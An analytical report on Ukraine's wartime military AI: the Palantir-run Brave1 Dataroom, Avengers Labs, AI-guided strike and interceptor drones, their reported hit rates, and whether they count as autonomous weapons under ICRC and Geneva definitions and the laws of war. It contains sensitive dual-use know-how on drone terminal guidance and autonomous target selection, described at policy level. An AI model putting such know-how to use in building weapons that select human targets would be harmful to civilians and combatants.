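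Only Ukrainian developers could apply to use the Dataroom at launch, and they had to pass a security check first. The ministry did not publish the criteria. Palantir told Lunden that only people with the necessary clearance could enter (*Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"*, 2026). Foreign companies may benefit later, since the government has suggested using the Dataroom to share battle-tested algorithms with allies.

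More than 100 companies had access to the Dataroom by 11 June 2026. In a May post quoted by the blog Events in Ukraine, Fedorov claimed that more than 100 companies were training over 80 models. If there were fewer models than companies, some companies were probably sharing a model or had not really started. The ministry claims that real data "significantly improves" the accuracy of target recognition, but it has not published accuracy figures for any model before and after training. The number of users is therefore still the main public measure of the Dataroom's success.

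### What Palantir supplies and what it gets

The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software, and its footage comes from Ukrainian forces. Palantir has worked with Ukraine since 2022. Fedorov said the company's other work includes analysis of air attacks, AI for processing intelligence and help with planning long-range strikes.

The official announcements omit the price of the deal, who owns the datasets, and whether Palantir can see the footage, keep it or use it elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* cites a 2020 Palantir blog post in which the company promised not to reuse clients' data for its own purposes. That is a general policy, and the Dataroom contract could be stricter or looser.

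Valerii Markus, a serviceman with a large online following, publicly asked what Ukraine was getting in return. dev.ua's *I see a disturbing picture* reports that he called the data one of the country's main strategic assets and worried that Ukrainians were "paying with blood" for something others could turn into money and influence. Markus conceded that he did not have all the information, and his suspicion that Palantir received the data in exchange for free software is unproven. The government could settle much of the matter by publishing who holds the rights.

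Another concern is that sensitive data could reach the US government. Lunden reported that Switzerland's armed forces stopped using Palantir after an internal audit warned of this risk. Palantir replied that there was "no truth to it whatsoever" and that customers fully control their data. The Swiss audit is not evidence that anyone has taken data from Ukraine.

The more ordinary problem is dependence on one foreign supplier. If Palantir raised its prices, or a US administration restricted what it could provide, Ukraine would have to rebuild the Dataroom on other software while its companies waited. A dispute would do more damage because Palantir has many other roles. Ukraine is developing some alternatives, including Marichka, its own AI system for planning battles. The title of Amir (2026) describes Marichka as targeting the one layer of Ukraine's "war stack" that Palantir "still owns",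 which seems to overlook the Dataroom.

### Avengers Labs and the A1 centre

Ukraine's Defence Ministry already has its own AI training platform, Avengers Labs, which the British government calls Avengers AI Labs. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies developed it, as well as DELTA, the system that puts battlefield information on a shared digital map. Brave1 has no stated role in Avengers Labs, although many news reports mention the platform alongside the Dataroom.

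The project began in 2022, when volunteers labelled footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. Those cameras became much less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine, so the team switched to drone video and wrote common rules for labelling it. It also set aside images for testing, including some of tanks under camouflage or anti-drone nets. By March 2025, according to Bondar, vetted developers could already train models on selected parts of the collection. In March 2026, Fedorov announced that allies would be able to use the data, as Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reported. Ukrainian companies gained formal access that August.

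The collection has 5 million labelled frames and covers far more than the Dataroom does, including tanks, artillery, air defences and infantry as well as drones. Its entry rules are also more open. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, companies must have no owners, managers or businesses tied to Russia, must not be under sanctions and must not operate in occupied territory. Those that qualify sign a licence with the ministry.

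Britain became the first foreign partner. The two governments signed an AI agreement in Kyiv on 24 August, and on 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The British government hopes to get technology that works without satellite navigation or a reliable radio link. One of the first pilot projects, intended for use in Britain, turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that can protect military bases, including from protesters, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

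The A1 Defense AI Center is an organisation that the Defence Ministry launched in March 2026, with British support, to analyse combat data, forecast Russian actions and develop autonomous systems and command tools. One of its projects, SPECTR, is meant to predict enemy moves and take over routine work at headquarters, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*.

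Brave1 has no stated role in A1 either, but both heads of the centre, Danylo Tsvok and Dmytro Ovcharenko, came from the Digital ministry, which oversees Brave1, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center “A1”*. A1 was the first in the ministry's planned series of technology centres. If these are the "competence centres" that Ihor Fedirko criticised for having no heads, A1 was an exception.

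### Systems in use

MaXon's interceptor has the clearest link to Brave1. The cluster's support helped the company close an investment round and take the interceptor from prototype to combat in less than a year. Published accounts do not say whether that support included a grant. They do not credit the Dataroom, and much of the work must have come before it opened. Brave1 has also run field trials of a new generation of FPV drones. The ministry reports that some were very effective in difficult conditions, but has not named them or said how much of their guidance is automatic.

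Bondar's study gives more detail on the guidance kits that manufacturers add to ordinary drones. It does not connect the three kits below to Brave1, so they show what Ukrainian industry had achieved rather than what the cluster paid for.

- **VGI-9** was one of the most widely used. The pilot finds a target and locks on, and the drone flies the rest of the way. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. The drone will usually hit a tank but may miss its weakest part.
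- **The Fourth Law's module** works in much the same way and cost about $50–100. It was already in serial production and in use at the front. The company also planned drones that would find targets, drop bombs and return without a pilot, but in March 2025 those functions were still in testing or development.
- **ZIR** goes further in recognising targets. Its software can pick out infantry, artillery, tanks and several kinds of vehicle from about a kilometre away. The list includes civilian cars, so recognising an object is clearly not enough to establish that it is a lawful target.

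AI also helps to aim guns. The ministry's June update lists "control of autonomous firing positions" among the functions in use at the front, which probably covers gun turrets. The update gives no product name or hit rate. Bondar reports that target recognition makes turrets more precise and that turrets can be mounted on trucks or ground robots.

### How well the software works

The best-known performance figure comes from Bondar's CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies confirmed the numbers to her. They were describing experience at the front, so the figure is more relevant than a test-range result. But it is still an estimate from interviews, and some of the companies sell the technology.

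The study describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is cautious, since its figures allow anything from 3.5 to eight times. Compared with the best pilots, who already succeed in 30–50 per cent of missions, the gain is closer to double. The software therefore probably helps average pilots most. Bondar found that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less. If commanders gave the new kits to their better crews first, some of the improvement came from the crews' skill.

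Bondar also reports that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This follows roughly from the hit rates, so it adds little evidence beyond them. At a success rate of 12 per cent, a unit needs about eight attempts on average for one hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two.

These kits were still rare when she wrote. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 2 million drones it produced that year. The Institute for the Study of War reached a similar conclusion in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025. Russia was also moving towards AI guidance, and its developers had just announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it.

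By June 2026 the Ukrainian ministry was reporting "dozens" of AI systems in use at the front to guide drones, navigate without GPS and find hidden equipment. It wanted to put computer vision on every front-line drone as soon as possible, so evidently many drones still lacked it.

The ministry has since reported that its detection system, which was trained on the Avengers data, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure comes from combat, but it covers video analysis rather than strikes. It is also given without a false-alarm rate, and a system can find more targets by flagging more objects. In September 2026 the ministry reported that three products tested on Avengers Labs were being used successfully in combat, but RBC-Ukraine's account of the announcement does not name them.

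The large totals reported for interceptor drones do not separate piloted interceptors from automated ones. Syrskyi reported that interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. MaXon's system passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region, but neither Brave1 nor the ministry has published how many Shaheds it attacked or how many it missed.

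There is even less evidence for drones that find their own targets. The ministry describes a drone that enters an assigned area, detects a target and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". It lists this among the most common uses for models trained on Avengers data, but gives no example from combat. "Acts" could mean reporting the target to an operator or attacking it, and the debate on autonomy centres on drones that attack targets they have found themselves.

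## Whether Ukraine's AI-guided drones are autonomous weapons

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon, so whether Ukraine's AI-guided drones qualify depends partly on the definition used. The two most influential come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, and from UN talks in Geneva. Governments hold those talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons.

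Under the ICRC's 2021 definition, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target, called a target profile. The user therefore does not choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

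The working text that the Geneva expert group discussed in 2024 and 2025 similarly covers systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes the weapons on the agenda in November 2026 in much the same way.

### Three cases

Most Ukrainian guidance kits follow a target that an operator has chosen. They fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person picked that particular tank or gun. Simple kits also fall outside the definition in the Geneva text. MaXon's interceptor is harder to classify because its software has to find the object that the operator marked on radar, and the Geneva text's words "identify and/or select" could cover that step. Under the ICRC's definition, the interceptor should not count as an autonomous weapon as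 long as the software finds the same object that the operator chose.

The ICRC would consider an interceptor that picks out a Shahed by itself an autonomous weapon, since it makes no exception for uncrewed targets. The Geneva talks may not cover an interceptor that attacks only drones, because their mandate concerns "lethal" autonomous weapons. Governments have long disagreed about whether that word excludes weapons aimed only at objects.

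The ICRC wants such an interceptor to be supervised by humans and limited in its kinds of target, area and duration of use, but not banned. A system that attacks only Shaheds, in a defined block of airspace, with a working way to cancel an attack, would come close to meeting those conditions. For decades, navies have used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

Both definitions cover a drone that picks human targets itself, and the ICRC wants to prohibit such drones. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The words "in practice" could matter a great deal in Ukraine, because a drone programmed to attack trucks is not designed to target people but will often kill the driver.

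The same drone can also move from one category to another. ZIR, the kit that can recognise infantry, is not autonomous while an operator picks the target. If its maker let the software attack whatever it recognised, the drone would become autonomous but look the same from outside. An inspector would need to see the code and the crew's orders to tell the difference.

### What the laws of war require

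Calling a weapon autonomous does not make it illegal. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets the main rules for attacks in wars between states. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

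An interceptor can satisfy the first rule, distinction, fairly easily, since few civilian objects look and fly like a Shahed. Predicting where the wreckage will land is harder. Distinction is much more difficult for a drone that attacks people, because soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected, and software trained to recognise a uniform would not necessarily detect either condition.

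Terminal guidance can limit the precautions an operator is able to take during an attack. If a civilian walks up to the target after lock-on and jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot call off the attack. This does not make every such strike unlawful, because armies also fire shells they cannot recall. But before lock-on, the operator has to consider what might change during the remaining seconds of flight.

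Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to check whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. A serious review of software that learns from data would need to cover what the model was trained on and how often it mistakes one object for another. A major update could require a new review.

### What Brave1 checks

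Brave1's published grant criteria cover novelty, technical level and readiness, but not this legal test. The EU4UA programme's compliance review and defence assessment could cover the laws of war, although neither name implies it. Monitoring after a grant tracks production and use.

Codification would be a natural point for a legal review. But units can now order some uncodified drones, which could miss the review if Ukraine conducts it during codification.

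This criticism concerns Brave1's transparency and does not show that its weapons are unlawful. The duty to review weapons under Article 36 falls on the Ukrainian state, which need not publish its reviews. Still, Brave1 could add a funding condition without waiting for a treaty. The EU's European Defence Fund already does not fund lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people.

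### Ukraine's rules and its experiments

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. These statements can both be true because the rule governs what crews may do now, while a policy would also determine what Ukraine may develop, test and export.

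The rule, if read literally, would be hard to apply to terminal guidance, which is mainly meant to keep working when nobody can see the video, so the ministry presumably accepts verification at lock-on.

Tests in Crimea are harder to reconcile with the rule. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, Fedorov said in July 2026, after losing his post, that the armed forces were testing AI systems there that select targets independently. By late August there were no reports of deaths from these attacks. The ministry may allow exceptions for trials, or the rule may apply only to interceptors.

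Fedorov expects autonomy to spread. He predicted that wars would become contests between autonomous drones run by AI, according to OBOZ.UA, and told an interviewer in August that people would increasingly withdraw from the front line, according to 24 Канал. These are forecasts by a former minister and do not commit the government. Hrytseniuk's aim for Brave1, to hit more targets without one person for every drone, also leaves open whether a person would approve each target, since one operator could approve ten targets in turn or the drones could attack without approval.

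Ukraine may have used fully autonomous weapons in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said of the drone. Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that a fully autonomous weapon has killed soldiers. His account is weak evidence because it comes from one person in the industry, but the attack he describes fits both definitions.

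If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the software did not distinguish lawful targets from other people. The attack's legality would have depended on whether commanders could be confident that everyone in the area was a lawful target for the whole flight. They could conceivably have been confident of this on a stretch of front without civilians, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would still have had no protection.

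### The Geneva talks

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates had to decide whether to start negotiating new rules.

Most states wanted negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

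*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority first backed, was weakened. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30.

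States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal force undecided. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The expert group had already adopted a heavily diluted report in September.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding treaty within a year. Ukraine was not among the leaders, and the article groups it with European and NATO states.

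Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it could refuse to join. Ukraine belonged to the mine ban while Russia did not, and in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the ban. It would probably hesitate to accept another restriction that did not bind Russia during the war.

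### Russia's autonomous guidance

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the general destination and the drone then chose what to hit there, such as propane tanks. According to Meduza, their evidence is that the drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and that the drones had cameras but no antennas linking them to an operator. The drones also carried small Nvidia computers, and experts said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

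The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end. The claim about target selection depends more on Ukrainian officials' reading of the code. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three people.

The case also shows a weakness in the definitions. A person chose the petrol station and the software chose the particular tank, so whether a human selected the target depends on which of the two counts as the target. The more broadly a user can define the target, the easier it is to claim that a human selected it.

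Jamming seems to be pushing Russia further in this direction. In October, Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) described how Russia was using mesh networks, in which drones relay radio signals to each other, to strike Kyiv with precision. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December that the capital now had one system to jam satellite navigation and another to jam radio control. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reported that Russian drones were therefore falling back on their own guidance and hitting essentially "anywhere" in Kyiv. An attack by 29 jet-powered drones on 2 December killed nine people and injured 47.

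It is unclear to what extent these drones chose their own targets. In a Financial Times report relayed by vlasti.net, Beskrestnov describes one program that makes a jammed drone search for a target until its fuel runs out, and another that makes it strike anywhere. Only the first has the drone select a target in the ICRC's sense. Scattered damage would be consistent with either program.

Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia is using the daytime attacks to calibrate its optical guidance (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Daylight gives cameras a better view, but it also makes the drones easier to shoot down, so Russia must expect some benefit from attacking by day. However, that benefit could simply be frightening people during the working day.

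### Is Ukraine right to pursue autonomy?

Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion and is short of soldiers. If it requires a radio link for every strike, Russia can defeat many of its drones by jamming. Ukrainian restraint would also do little to stop Russia from pursuing autonomous drones, which Ukrainian officials say it has been testing in Zaporizhzhia since May.

Ukraine must obey the laws of war even when it is defending itself and even when Russia breaks them. But the arguments from self-defence and Russian violations justify a good deal of automation, particularly against Shaheds, because a wrong decision not to intercept one can kill people in an apartment block. According to the report on vlasti.net, the UN's monitoring mission recorded 372 civilians killed in government-controlled Ukraine in October, twice as many as a year earlier.

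Critics' first worry is misidentification. In a study of Russian autonomous weapons, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology site AIN observe that large numbers of cheap drones can make up for even a 25 per cent error rate. That may be true for an army that only wants to destroy more targets, but larger numbers increase the danger to civilians, since 1,000 attacks at that rate would mean 250 errors. The 25 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any Ukrainian system. Defenders can fairly reply that frightened, tired pilots also make mistakes, but comparing them with software would require error rates for both under similar conditions.

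Keeping a person in the process may not solve this. Researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warn that operators can trust a machine's suggestions too much, especially when there are more suggestions and less time to check each one. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to AI. He also accepts that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever it has.

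An operator with a clear picture and several seconds to decide can stop some bad attacks, so Hoskins goes too far if he means that approval is worthless. The Molfar and AIN study cites work by the UN's disarmament research institute, which found that control depends on the interface, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available. A cancel button alone is therefore poor evidence of human control. But an operator who usually agrees with the software may still be exercising control, because the software may be right most of the time.

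It can also be difficult to hold anyone responsible for a drone's mistake. If a drone kills a family after mistaking their car for a military vehicle, the commander may have followed the rules, the operator may never have seen the car, and the developer may have disclosed the risk. Ukraine as a state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but a court might struggle to convict any individual. Records of the model version, the assigned area and the last human decision would help establish who was at fault, but they would not help much if commanders could use a weapon whose behaviour they did not understand. This is one reason the ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

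Campaigners also fear that governments will use force more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. This is a weak objection to Ukraine's defence of its own territory, because Russia started the war. It is more serious for countries that might buy the technology later.

The hardest objection to answer is that temporary exceptions may become normal. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Each step is easy to defend on its own, from guidance for the last few hundred metres, to automatic recognition, to searching without a link. The Defence Ministry's ban is a barrier, but the Crimea tests suggest it is not very firm. Ukraine could allow autonomous attacks on uncrewed aircraft while keeping human selection for any target that may contain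 people. This would preserve most of the benefit against Shaheds but give up some drones that could get through jamming at the front.

These objections apply to any army with such weapons. They count against Brave1 in particular only where it funds or promotes a system without adequate checks.

### When AI trained on this war goes abroad

Hardware is unlikely to limit the spread of this technology. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computers found in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars, and that Russia can get them through resale markets even though Nvidia does not sell them there. A simpler Russian navigation module runs on a single-board computer costing about $100. Labelled combat footage is much harder to obtain, so Ukraine's decisions about data matter more than its decisions about hardware.

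A model that recognises Shaheds should work fairly well in another country, because a Shahed looks much the same there. The buyer would still need to test it against local light aircraft and birds. Models for ground targets are riskier to reuse elsewhere. Both Russia and Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising a tank's type does not establish which side it is on. In another war, fighters and civilians may drive the same pickup trucks, and training data from eastern Ukraine may not include crowded markets.

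A foreign buyer should therefore do its own legal review and retest the model for the place where it will operate. Success in Ukraine would be useful evidence that the drone can fly through jamming, but would do little to show that it can recognise civilians elsewhere.

Ukraine has kept some control over the data by not letting British companies working with Avengers Labs download the footage. But the arrangement is meant to produce trained models, which can be copied, sold or retrained after they leave the secure system. Contracts could ban resale and require permission for new kinds of target, as arms exporters often do with weapons. Those terms would be difficult to enforce, since a model can be copied without anything going missing.

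Russia could also obtain Ukrainian models without buying them, by recovering a drone that lands intact behind Russian lines. Ukrainian experts could inspect the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone because its makers had not encrypted it, and Russia could learn just as much from a Ukrainian drone.
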